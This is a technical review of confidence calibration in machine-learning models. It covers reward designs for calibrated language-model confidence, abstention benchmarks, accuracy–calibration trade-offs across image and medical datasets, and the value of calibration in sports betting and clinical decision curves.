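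Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.91, which is 0.31 too high. The variance of its correctness is 0.24, and the covariance between its confidence and its correctness is 0.024. With a fixed target, the measure is −0.015, a slight conflict. Including the missing effect changes it to +0.13.

The two results are compatible because Damani and colleagues describe the point where the reward is highest, while Ma and colleagues describe a single small step in training. A model could lose some accuracy on the way to a point where both accuracy and calibration are good. In practice, training doesn't always reach the highest reward, so Damani and colleagues' proof can't guarantee that accuracy won't suffer.

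The Brier reward could also reduce accuracy in a simpler way. At a stated confidence *q*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², a difference of 2*q*. A model therefore gains 1.8 by being right when it states 0.9, but only 0.4 when it states 0.2. Under the plain reward, it gains 1 in both cases. The Brier reward thus gives the model the least incentive to find the right answer on questions it considers hard. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this effect if all the answers in a group have the same confidence, so the effect can explain only part of any loss of accuracy.

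### Separate rewards, and a reward for agreement

Ma and colleagues found that the Brier reward reduced accuracy, and they designed a method, DCPO, to avoid this. In DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for being right affects only the tokens before the marker, and the reward for calibration affects only those after it. The target for the confidence is the average of the answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group.

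The table shows averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B.

| Reward | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| Right or wrong | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Right or wrong | Stated number | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| With Brier score | Stated number | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Training with the Brier reward gave an accuracy 3.9 points lower than training with the plain reward. Some of this loss may come from the longer instructions, because prompting the plainly trained model to output its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points. DCPO's model also outputs its confidence but lost no accuracy, which suggests that training with a suitable reward can prevent the loss.

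Accuracy fell most on the hardest tests, as expected from the weaker incentive. On MATH-500, where the plainly trained model was 90.4% accurate, the Brier reward lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, accuracy fell from 42.5% to 32.8%. That test has only 30 questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

DCPO's calibration reward isn't quite right either, because it penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, but it can't tell which ones. The targets are 0.9 for the right answers and 0.4 for the wrong ones, and the average gap is smallest when the model states 0.9 confidence for every answer, even though only 80% are right. Squaring the gap would fix this, because the average squared gap is smallest at the mean of the targets,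 which is 0.8.

Ma and colleagues also tried to correct the plainly trained model with a small network that reads its token probabilities, but the ECE rose from 0.248 to 0.271. They conclude that corrections after training aren't enough. However, the second language model in Damani and colleagues' experiments worked much better. It could read the question and the whole reasoning, which contain information that token probabilities lack.

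Yu and colleagues base confidence on agreement between answers instead of a stated number. Their reward includes the usual 1 for a right answer, plus a bonus based on agreement with other answers to the same question. The bonus is larger when a right answer agrees with the others or a wrong answer disagrees. After training, frequent agreement should therefore be a sign that an answer is right.

They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, without giving them any documents to consult. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 18.8% and an ECE of 0.295. The plain reward raised its accuracy to 30.8% and lowered its ECE to 0.257, while the new reward raised its accuracy to 27.0% and lowered its ECE to 0.098. Averaged over the three models, accuracy rose relative to the untuned model by 32.1% with the plain reward and 22.7% with the new one, so the new reward kept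 about 70% of the gain. On three other sets of questions, accuracy rose by 0.3% with the plain reward and fell by 1.1% with the new one.

The bonus can reduce accuracy. Suppose a group of eight answers has one right answer and seven different wrong ones. The right answer agrees with none of the others, so it gets no bonus, while each wrong answer gets the full bonus. When Yu and colleagues used the bonus without the reward for being right, accuracy fell to about 3%. In the full method, the bonus has a weight of 0.8 at the start of training, so the right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets 0.8. By the end the weight is 1.2, so each wrong answer gets more than the right one. Yu and colleagues expect such groups to be rare by then, but these groups would still occur on hard questions.

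### Declining to answer

Chatbot users seldom see a probability, but they do notice whether the model gives an answer or an "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The "hallucination rate", or guess rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right.

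The table shows October 2026 results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the three models with the highest net scores. Some percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores and rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
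| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

The order by accuracy is the reverse of the order by net score. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones as Carbon. Fable 5.1 is the best choice if a wrong answer does no harm, but Carbon is the best choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a guess rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so frequent guessing isn't limited to one company's models.

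More accurate models don't have to guess more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero in the benchmark's first results. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy. It was right 54% of the time but had a guess rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less and is at least as accurate, on a later version of the test that omits the questions most models could answer.

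A low guess rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, at 4%, but its net score was no higher than 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. In an earlier round, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The guess rate doesn't measure calibration either. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and reports 60% confidence each time. Answering 100 questions gives it a net score of 20 (60 right minus 40 wrong), while declining them all gives it 0, so it should always answer. Its guess rate is 100%, although it is perfectly calibrated. A badly calibrated model can also decline exactly the questions it would get wrong. If its confidence is 90% whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is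 wrong, a cut-off of 85% removes every mistake.

How well a fixed cut-off works depends on whether the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration matters when the user wants to choose the cut-off based on how bad each kind of error is, as with any other decision threshold.

Training for a low ECE can make a model worse at choosing which questions to decline. Yu and colleagues compared models trained with the Brier reward to untuned models on four sets of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the training lowered the average ECE slightly, from 0.173 to 0.163. But the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 75% to 70%. When the models answered only the questions they were most confident about, average accuracy across all possible cut-offs fell from 57% to 54%. The untuned model's confidence came from 16 sampled answers and the trained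 model's from a single stated number, so part of the difference may come from how confidence was obtained rather than from the training.

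## Does the trade-off look the same on every dataset?

A trade-off between accuracy and calibration can mean that improving a model's calibration lowers its accuracy, or that more accurate models tend to be worse calibrated to begin with. The CalArena experiments mostly contradict the first claim, since a suitable recalibration method hardly changed accuracy on average. Whether more accurate models start out worse calibrated depends on the models and the dataset.

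*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a paper on models that control robots, describes how researchers misread a 2017 finding about networks that had not been recalibrated as evidence that improving accuracy worsens calibration. Some then proposed new training losses that could lower accuracy, although recalibrating an accurate network was usually enough, except when the data changed after training.

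### From overconfident to underconfident

Guo and colleagues made the 2017 finding by comparing older and newer neural networks. A 2005 study had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. In 2017, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, was still well calibrated, but the much deeper and more accurate ResNet-110 was badly overconfident on CIFAR-100. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after temperature scaling.

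| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 3.0% → 0.9% | 4.9% → 2.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% → 0.8% | 16.5% → 1.3% |

Even in the original evidence for the trend, the size of the trade-off depends on the dataset. Before correction, the more accurate network is worse calibrated by under 2 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 12 on CIFAR-100. After a correction that fits a single number, it is slightly better calibrated on both.

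*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families. The newest were among the most accurate and the best calibrated on ImageNet. They included *vision transformers*, which split an image into patches and compare them with one another, whereas older *convolutional* networks scan the image with small filters. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but had a slightly higher ECE, a weaker form of the 2017 pattern.

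Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance...*, extended the comparison to 523 models and found almost no correlation between accuracy and ECE across all of them. Within a model family the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied between families. In this table, a positive rank correlation means that the more accurate models in a family were better calibrated.

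| Family | Models | Correlation of accuracy with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 28 | +0.89 |
| NFNet | 13 | +0.78 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 31 | −0.17 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 |
| DLA | 10 | −0.90 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.98 |

Looking only at RegNetY would suggest a severe trade-off, while looking only at XCiT would suggest the opposite. All these results come from the same dataset, so the dataset can't fully explain the difference.

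Minderer and colleagues suspected that a network's design was a major cause. They had ruled out the amount of training data as the main cause because increasing one convolutional network's initial training data from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its ECE after temperature scaling at about 1.8%. But Galil and colleagues found that vision transformers were exceptionally well calibrated only when developers trained them in certain ways. The successful training recipes had little in common except that they all used 4,096 images per training step, more than the others did, and nobody has shown that this explains the better calibration.

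The trend changed again with newer image models. *Beyond Overconfidence* compared three of them with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, this time because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, so its average confidence was about 77% if it was underconfident at every confidence level. An older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 1.6% compared with 2.1% for the transformer. The underconfidence probably comes from training methods such as label smoothing and mixup, but a comparison of six already trained models can't establish that.

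Minderer and colleagues also tested whether to choose a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. They compared two convolutional models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. Users could decline to act on the least confident predictions for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model led to a lower total penalty as long as users declined no more than 70% of cases. However, this test hardly involves calibration, because if users decline the same share of cases with both models, only the order of each model's confidences affects the result.

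### The number of bins can reverse the trend

Some disagreements about the trend come from how researchers measure ECE. Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling to one family of convolutional models and plotted ECE against the error rate. The points lay close to a line, but the number of bins determined whether it rose or fell.

This happens because ECE counts chance variation as error. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, and one is right 80% of the time in every bin and the other 70%. With 15 bins of about 2,700 images each, chance alone gives both an ECE below 0.01. With 5,000 bins of 8 images each, it gives the more accurate model an ECE of about 0.12 and the less accurate one about 0.13. Accuracy varies more by chance when it is closer to 50%, so small bins make the less accurate model look worse calibrated. Real differences between recalibrated models are often only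 one or two percentage points, so this bias can hide or reverse them.

### Nearly 40,000 network designs on three datasets

Comparisons of published models mix differences in size, design and training. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this by using a public collection of small convolutional networks, in which all networks of the same type had the same training schedule. The 117,702 networks it describes as unique are 39,234 designs, each trained separately on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and 120 classes of ImageNet shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

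They took the 6,466 designs that differ in how their layers connect, ranked them by ECE on each dataset, and compared the rankings using *Kendall's correlation*. This is 1 if two rankings put every pair of designs in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

The ranking on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have very similar images. It had no correlation with the ranking on the ImageNet subset, and the correlation was negative among the 1,000 most accurate designs. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, which both have at least 100 classes, were more strongly correlated. The ImageNet subset has only 3,000 test images, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but noise moves a correlation towards zero and wouldn't normally make it negative. The results for eleven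 vision transformers also showed little agreement between the ImageNet subset and either CIFAR dataset.

A developer therefore can't assume that a design with low ECE on a standard dataset will be well calibrated on another. Even on a single dataset, CIFAR-10, the correlation between ECE before and after temperature scaling was close to zero, so choosing a network by its raw ECE is pointless if it will be recalibrated.

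Among networks with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones had a lower ECE, but there was no clear pattern across all the networks. This is probably because fully trained networks are nearly always confident. The best ones were about 94% accurate with an ECE of about 4%, which puts their average confidence around 98%. With the same confidence, a network with 91% accuracy would have an ECE of about 7%, so higher accuracy alone would improve calibration.

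The effect of network size also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose and then fell as networks grew. Widening the layers changed ECE only modestly there, but raised it from 3% to 8% on the ImageNet subset. Guo and colleagues had seen ECE grow with width on CIFAR-100, and would have found a much weaker effect on CIFAR-10.

Tao and colleagues also used automatic search to look for networks with a good balance of accuracy and calibration. One search method found a network with 94.0% accuracy and an ECE of 4.3% when it optimised only for accuracy, and one with 93.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.9% when it used a combined score that favoured calibration. This trade-off compares poorly with temperature scaling, which reduced the ECE of all five CIFAR-10 networks in Guo and colleagues' experiments from between 3% and 5% to below 1%, with no loss of accuracy.

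### Medical images

Unlike these collections, medical datasets are often small, have few classes, and contain many more healthy patients than sick ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* tested image models on four of them (X-rays, ultrasound scans, skin photographs and retinal scans), ranging in size from about 800 to 110,000 images. Convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were old or new, so the good results for transformers on ImageNet didn't carry over.

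In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) adapted eight *vision-language models* to retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. These models learn to match images with text and can classify an image by finding the description that fits it best. Most of the experiments used *prompt tuning*, which leaves the model unchanged and learns only a short numerical prompt, here from 16 labelled images per class. They ran each of the 546 combinations of model, dataset and calibration method three times, for a total of 1,638 experiments.

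Researchers calculated the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across datasets for each model and method. With temperature scaling and two training-time methods, the correlation was often negative, so accuracy and calibration improved together. With another method, which penalizes scores outside the untuned model's range, it was consistently positive, so higher accuracy came with worse calibration. They conclude that there is no universal trade-off.

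The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. There were only two X-ray datasets, and two points always lie on a straight line, so their correlation is exactly +1 or −1 however the models perform. The tissue slides come from three datasets and the retinal photographs from four. Even with four points, a correlation must be beyond ±0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

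In one model's published results on the four retinal datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.73 with ordinary prompt tuning and +0.57 when the training loss also rewards a larger gap between the true class's score and the others. Neither correlation is statistically significant. They also measure whether a model is better calibrated on the datasets it finds easier, not whether more accurate models are worse calibrated.

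Comparing different prompt-tuning methods on the same datasets is closer to the original question. The table gives averages over the four retinal datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HiCroPL | 75.5% | 3.5% |
| PromptSRC | 72.0% | 11.5% |
| MaPLe | 69.3% | 5.4% |
| CoOp | 69.2% | 4.4% |
| KgCoOp | 68.1% | 4.8% |
| ProGrad | 66.3% | 23.1% |

Someone choosing from all the methods that Sharifdeen and colleagues list would face no trade-off here. In their detailed results, HiCroPL is more accurate and much better calibrated than PromptSRC, which they describe as the most accurate method, and ProGrad is the worst on both measures. They see a clear trade-off, which does appear when PromptSRC is compared with the three methods below it, which are less accurate but better calibrated.

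The order changes on other datasets. Of the five methods tested, PromptSRC had the lowest ECE on one set of chest X-rays, at 1.1%. On Kather, a set of tissue slides, ProGrad had the lowest ECE, at 4.8%, but was only 50% accurate. HiCroPL was 85% accurate on the same slides with an ECE of 9.0%, so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking a much less accurate model. The exact figures need some caution because the published tables give identical results for MaPLe and KgCoOp on all three tissue datasets, which looks like a copying error.

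Sharifdeen and colleagues also tested whether the best calibration method on one dataset remains the best on data from elsewhere. They trained on one dataset of each kind, ranked seven methods by ECE, and ranked them again on images from other sources. Across 30 tests, the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was −0.06. Seventeen correlations were negative, and none was significantly positive.

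A single test of seven methods can easily miss a real correlation, since the correlation counts as significant only if the two rankings agree on almost all of the 21 pairs. The average near zero is better evidence, although the tests aren't independent because they share models and datasets. Two other calibration measures gave more stable rankings when the new images were similar to the old ones.

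Minderer and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their experiments, the models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so on several sets of unusual or altered images. The two results are compatible, because Minderer and colleagues compared whole families of models, which differed a great deal, while Sharifdeen and colleagues compared ways of calibrating the same model. Minderer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the ranking of calibration methods changed when the data shifted. Good results on familiar data may therefore help more in choosing a model than in choosing how to calibrate it.

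### Why the results differ

**The gap between training and test error.** Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offer the most general explanation. They start from an inequality that holds for any two numbers:

$$\text{test ECE}\le\text{training ECE}+|\text{test ECE}-\text{training ECE}|$$

They then make two claims based on experiments. The first is that networks trained on ordinary log loss are almost perfectly calibrated on their own training data, even when they still make many mistakes on it. The second is that ECE grows between training and test data by no more than the error rate does. Together these give

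$$\text{test ECE}\lesssim|\text{test error}-\text{training error}|$$

Suppose one network has an error rate of 20% on its training data and 22% on test data. Its ECE should be at most about 2%. A second network has memorized its training data, so its error rate is 0% there and 10% on test data, and its ECE can be as high as 10%. The second network is more accurate but may be much worse calibrated, which is the pattern from 2017. If a developer instead improves accuracy by adding data, the gap between training and test error shrinks, and accuracy and calibration improve together.

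Carrell and colleagues tested this on artificial images of cars and trucks. They trained some networks repeatedly on the same 10,000 images and gave others new images in every epoch. A vision transformer trained on the fixed set was well calibrated early on, when its test error was still above 20%. As it memorized the images, its test error fell and its ECE rose until the two were close. Networks that kept getting new images had an ECE of 5% or less for most of training. The bound held for every type of network they tried, and in a ten-class version of the experiment.

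This is good evidence for networks trained from scratch on ordinary log loss, but Carrell and colleagues haven't proved the bound and say it isn't universal. It probably doesn't cover models like ConvNeXt, which are trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing makes a network underconfident even on its training data, so the training ECE is no longer close to zero.

A dataset's difficulty may affect calibration more than its number of classes. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-110 had an ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 16.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. But CIFAR-100 is also much harder and has only a tenth as many training images per class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes. When they classified film reviews into two or five levels of sentiment, the ECE was almost the same (6.6% and 6.7%). They also point out that the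 two datasets with an ECE below 1% had error rates of only 2% and 3%.

The best evidence on the effect of wrong labels is the post-hoc reversal that Ranjan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where only the labels differed between versions of the dataset. Minderer and colleagues found that models first trained on social media hashtags were worse calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. This is consistent with wrong labels harming calibration, but those models differed in other ways too. Sharifdeen and colleagues list wrong labels and unequal class sizes among the causes of poor calibration in medicine, but they didn't vary either one separately.

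**Unequal class sizes.** Although the benchmarks don't isolate this cause, a simple calculation shows how a change in the share of positives breaks calibration. If the disease looks the same everywhere and only its frequency changes, the correct odds for each patient change by a fixed factor:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{odds of disease in the new clinic}}{\text{odds of disease in the training data}}$$

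Suppose half the patients in the training data have the disease, and a calibrated model gives a patient a probability of 0.5. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has it, that patient's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so the correct probability is 0.1. The model still ranks patients equally well. Resampling the training data to balance the classes causes the same kind of error.

A held-out set large enough to fit a calibration method on one dataset can be too small on another. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images for both CIFAR datasets. Matrix scaling has 110 parameters for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred. It reduced ResNet-110's ECE to 1.0% on CIFAR-10 but increased it to 25.5% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling worked well on both.

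Under distribution shift, such as when images become blurred or come from a new source, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. When Sharifdeen and colleagues trained and tested one model on the same retinal datasets, it had an average accuracy of 69% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.4%. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other three, its accuracy fell to 33% and its ECE rose to 34%.

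But a shift doesn't always make calibration worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* tested its six models on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in a similar way to ImageNet. ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the three older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the three newer ones. The newer models were already underconfident, so the shift partly cancelled their error. The invented figures below illustrate this with a shift that lowers accuracy by 16 points and confidence by 10.

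| Model | Accuracy / confidence before | Accuracy / confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, overconfident | 80% / 83% | 64% / 73% | +3 | +9 |
| Newer, underconfident | 86% / 77% | 70% / 67% | −9 | −3 |
| Newer, recalibrated | 86% / 86% | 70% / 76% | 0 | +6 |

Recalibration improves the newer model's calibration on familiar data but worsens it after the shift, because it removes underconfidence that would have offset the shift's effect. This matches the results for EVA, one of the newer models, whose ECE on the most heavily corrupted images was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. For an overconfident model, the same reasoning favours recalibration, because the correction reduces overconfidence while the shift increases it.

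## What happened when calibration was put first in betting and medicine?

In betting and medicine, a wrong probability costs money or leads to the wrong treatment, so researchers can measure the benefit of good calibration. In the best-known betting study, models chosen for calibration made a profit and models chosen for accuracy lost money, but the evidence is weaker than those results suggest. The medical cases mostly favour recalibrating a good model over switching to a worse one.

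### What a bettor needs to know

Suppose a basketball team has a 60% chance of winning. A bookmaker offers odds of 1.55 on this team and 2.60 on its opponent, so a winning $1 bet pays back $1.55 or $2.60, including the stake. If a bet has a true chance *q* of winning at odds *o*, the average profit per dollar is *qo* − 1:

$$\text{favourite: }0.60\times1.55-1=-0.07\qquad\text{underdog: }0.40\times2.60-1=+0.04$$

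Backing the favourite wins more often but loses an average of 7 cents per dollar, while backing the underdog usually fails but earns an average of 4 cents. A bet is worthwhile if the probability of winning, *q*, is above 1/*o*, where *o* is the decimal odds, so the decision threshold changes with the odds for each game. Here it is 0.645 for the favourite and 0.385 for the underdog. The amount by which their sum exceeds 1 is the bookmaker's margin.

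Accuracy does not depend on the betting odds. A model that gives the favourite a 0.60 probability of winning and one that gives it 0.70 are equally accurate, since both pick it to win. But a bettor using the second model expects to earn 8.5 cents per dollar on the favourite, and so makes a losing bet.

### One season of basketball

In *Machine learning for sports betting*, Walsh and Joshi (2024) trained models on several seasons of NBA games and ran betting experiments on one season, using published odds. They compared the returns of models selected for calibration with those of models selected for accuracy. The returns in an earlier version of the paper (Walsh and Joshi, 2023) were very different.

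| Return on investment | Chosen by calibration | Chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 version, average | +34.69% | −35.17% |
| 2024 version, best case | +36.93% | +5.56% |
| 2023 version, average | +110.42% | +2.98% |
| 2023 version, best case | +902.01% | +222.84% |

Calibration wins in every row, but the size of its advantage is anyone's guess. Between the two versions, the average return on the accurate models went from a small profit to a heavy loss. (*A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) reports the later result as "69.86% higher average returns", but 69.86 is the gap in percentage points.)

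The returns are also hard to believe as profit per dollar staked. At odds of about 2.0, which imply roughly even chances, a return of +35% means winning 67% of bets, and a return of −35% means winning only 32%. Picking sides at random would lose only the bookmaker's margin, usually a few percent, and anyone who bet against the 32% strategy each time would have made a large profit. A best case of +902% is impossible at such odds, since a winning bet at 2.0 earns 100%. That figure is almost certainly the growth of a bankroll, which depends heavily on how much of it is staked on each bet.

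The returns are also subject to chance. At odds of 2.0, the standard error of the return is about 10 percentage points on 100 bets and about 3 points on 1,000. All the bets come from the same season, so one team's unexpected collapse could affect many of them. The calibrated models' average return in the 2024 version is only about two points below their best case, which suggests that they made much the same bets. If so, the average is no stronger evidence than a single result.

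### Stakes can matter more than predictions

Many bettors use the *Kelly criterion*, which sets each stake so that the bankroll grows as fast as possible in the long run. If the bettor's probability is *p*, the stake is this share of the bankroll:

$$f=\frac{po-1}{o-1}$$

Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, give an example in which a badly wrong model still makes money under this rule. A team's true chance of winning is 0.6, the bookmaker offers odds of 2.0, and the bettor's model estimates the chance at 0.9. A bettor who stakes $1 every time earns 20% on average, because the true chance is above the threshold of 0.5.

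Under the Kelly criterion, the same bettor would stake 80% of the bankroll. Each win then multiplies the bankroll by 1.8 and each loss multiplies it by 0.2. After six wins and four losses, about 5% of the bankroll is left. With the correct probability of 0.6, the stake would be 20%, and the same ten results would increase the bankroll by 22%.

Hubáček and Šír show that, without a bookmaker's margin, the growth rate under the Kelly criterion is

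$$D(r\,\|\,m)-D(r\,\|\,t)$$

where *r* is the true probability, *m* the bookmaker's, *t* the bettor's, and *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This equals the bookmaker's log loss minus the bettor's. A Kelly bettor should therefore choose a model by log loss, which counts both calibration and refinement errors. Neither accuracy nor the ECE would reliably pick the right one.

Even then, good calibration may not be enough. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) tested language models' forecasts in markets where people bet on future events, and found that models can lose money steadily despite good overall accuracy and calibration. With Kelly stakes, many models lost everything, because a single large bet on a poorly estimated advantage can wipe out a bankroll.

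### Disagreeing with the bookmaker in the right places

A calibrated model can lose money because the bookmaker may know more than the model does. Suppose home teams win 70% of the games in one half of a season's fixtures and 30% in the other half, and a model gives every home team a chance of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated. The bookmaker can tell the two kinds of game apart and offers odds of 3.2 on the home team in the second kind. The model's user expects a profit of 60% on that bet but loses 4%:

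$$0.5\times3.2-1=+0.60\qquad 0.3\times3.2-1=-0.04$$

Calibrated probabilities are guaranteed to leave no user with regret only when the payoffs are the same for every case with a given stated probability. A bookmaker sets payoffs game by game and offers long odds on teams that are likely to lose, so the guarantee doesn't apply here. To be safe, the bettor would need probabilities that stay correct among games with the same odds. Recalibrating the model on its own output can't achieve this, because the error is a grouping loss.

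Hubáček and Šír explain betting profits differently. A bookmaker has to price every game, while a bettor can choose which bets to take and only has to know whether a price is too high or too low. A bettor who stakes the same amount each time picks the wrong side only if the bookmaker's probability lies between the true probability and the bettor's estimate. If all three numbers were random, this would happen in two of their six possible orders, so the bettor would pick the right side two thirds of the time without knowing anything about the game.

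A model that repeats the bookmaker's mistakes is useless for betting, however accurate it is. Suppose each team has a true chance of 0.5, but the bookmaker gives the home team 0.3. If the model also predicts 0.3, its user has no reason to bet. If it predicts 0.7, it is equally wrong, but its user backs the home team at odds of 3.33 and makes an average profit of 67% of the stake.

Hubáček and Šír therefore propose *decorrelation*, training a model so that its errors resemble the bookmaker's as little as possible. They prove that when stakes are flat and estimates are right on average, profit is highest if the model's errors are exactly opposite to the bookmaker's. Decorrelation can backfire if the model is already better than the bookmaker. The theory also mostly leaves out the bookmaker's margin. Real bookmakers are far better than random, and if a price is wrong by less than the margin,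 neither side of the bet is profitable.

*Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization* (Hubáček, 2024) tested the idea on the NBA with a neural network that used data on individual players. The network was worse than the market by conventional measures, but decorrelation still produced profits in simulations and on real data. Decorrelation is therefore a serious alternative to Walsh and Joshi's explanation. We can't tell from returns alone whether the models they chose for calibration earned more because their probabilities were right or because they happened to disagree with the bookmaker in better places.

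A football study also fails to show that better calibration leads to higher profit. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) simulated bets during 280 matches, with stakes chosen so that every winning bet paid back the same amount. Bets based on its main model made a 1.4% profit, although the model was less well calibrated than the market (ECE of 0.022 against 0.013). The highest profit, 3.2%, came from one of the least accurate models. But removing the six most profitable matches turned the main model's profit into a loss, and the paper describes its betting results as preliminary. Results from a single NBA season could easily depend on a few games in the same way.

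Walsh and Joshi's study is a good reason not to choose a betting model by accuracy, but only weak evidence for choosing a less accurate model. It compares two ways of selecting a model and doesn't show what the accurate models would have earned after recalibration.

### Decision curves

Medical researchers usually report AUC rather than accuracy, so they normally choose between a model that ranks patients better and one that gives more reliable probabilities.

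Net benefit measures how useful a model is for making decisions, and it weights each false positive by the odds of the decision threshold. A *decision curve* plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the curves for treating everybody and treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into four groups:

| Patients | Have the disease | True risk |
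|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 150 | 35 | 23% |
| 250 | 10 | 4% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% |

If the model is calibrated and the threshold is 20%, doctors treat the first two groups. They reach 85 patients with the disease and treat 165 without it. The odds of a 20% threshold are 1 to 4, so the net benefit is

$$\frac{85-165\times\tfrac14}{1000}=0.044$$

Suppose one version of the model overestimates the third group's risk at 25%, while another underestimates the second group's risk at only 4%. Both versions still rank the groups in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged.

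| Net benefit | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| Risk too high (treats three groups) | 0.074 | −0.006 |
| Risk too low (treats one group) | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| Treat everybody | 0.053 | −0.125 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

At a treatment threshold of 20%, the overestimating version is worse than treating nobody, because only 95 of the 500 patients it flags (19%) have the disease. At 5%, the underestimating version is worse than treating everybody, because 5.6% of the patients it leaves untreated have the disease. Each version does much less harm at the other threshold.

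A model can also fail this test in real data. In one of Hoessly's examples, a model predicted outcomes for seriously ill hospital patients from age and blood pressure alone. At thresholds between roughly 10% and 23%, using the model was worse than treating everybody.

### A better ranking and twice as many patients

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. In a study of 2 million British patients, Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771 for QRISK2. But Framingham was the worse guide to treatment because it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated.

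Doctors traditionally treated patients with a risk of at least 20%. Under this rule, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. Many of the additional men would have a true risk below 20%.

QRISK2 is clearly the better choice if doctors have to use the models as they are. But the comparison is a weak argument for giving up a better ranking, since the models' AUCs differ by only 0.005. Recalibrating Framingham would lower its risk estimates and keep its ranking, so it should then select patients about as well as QRISK2.

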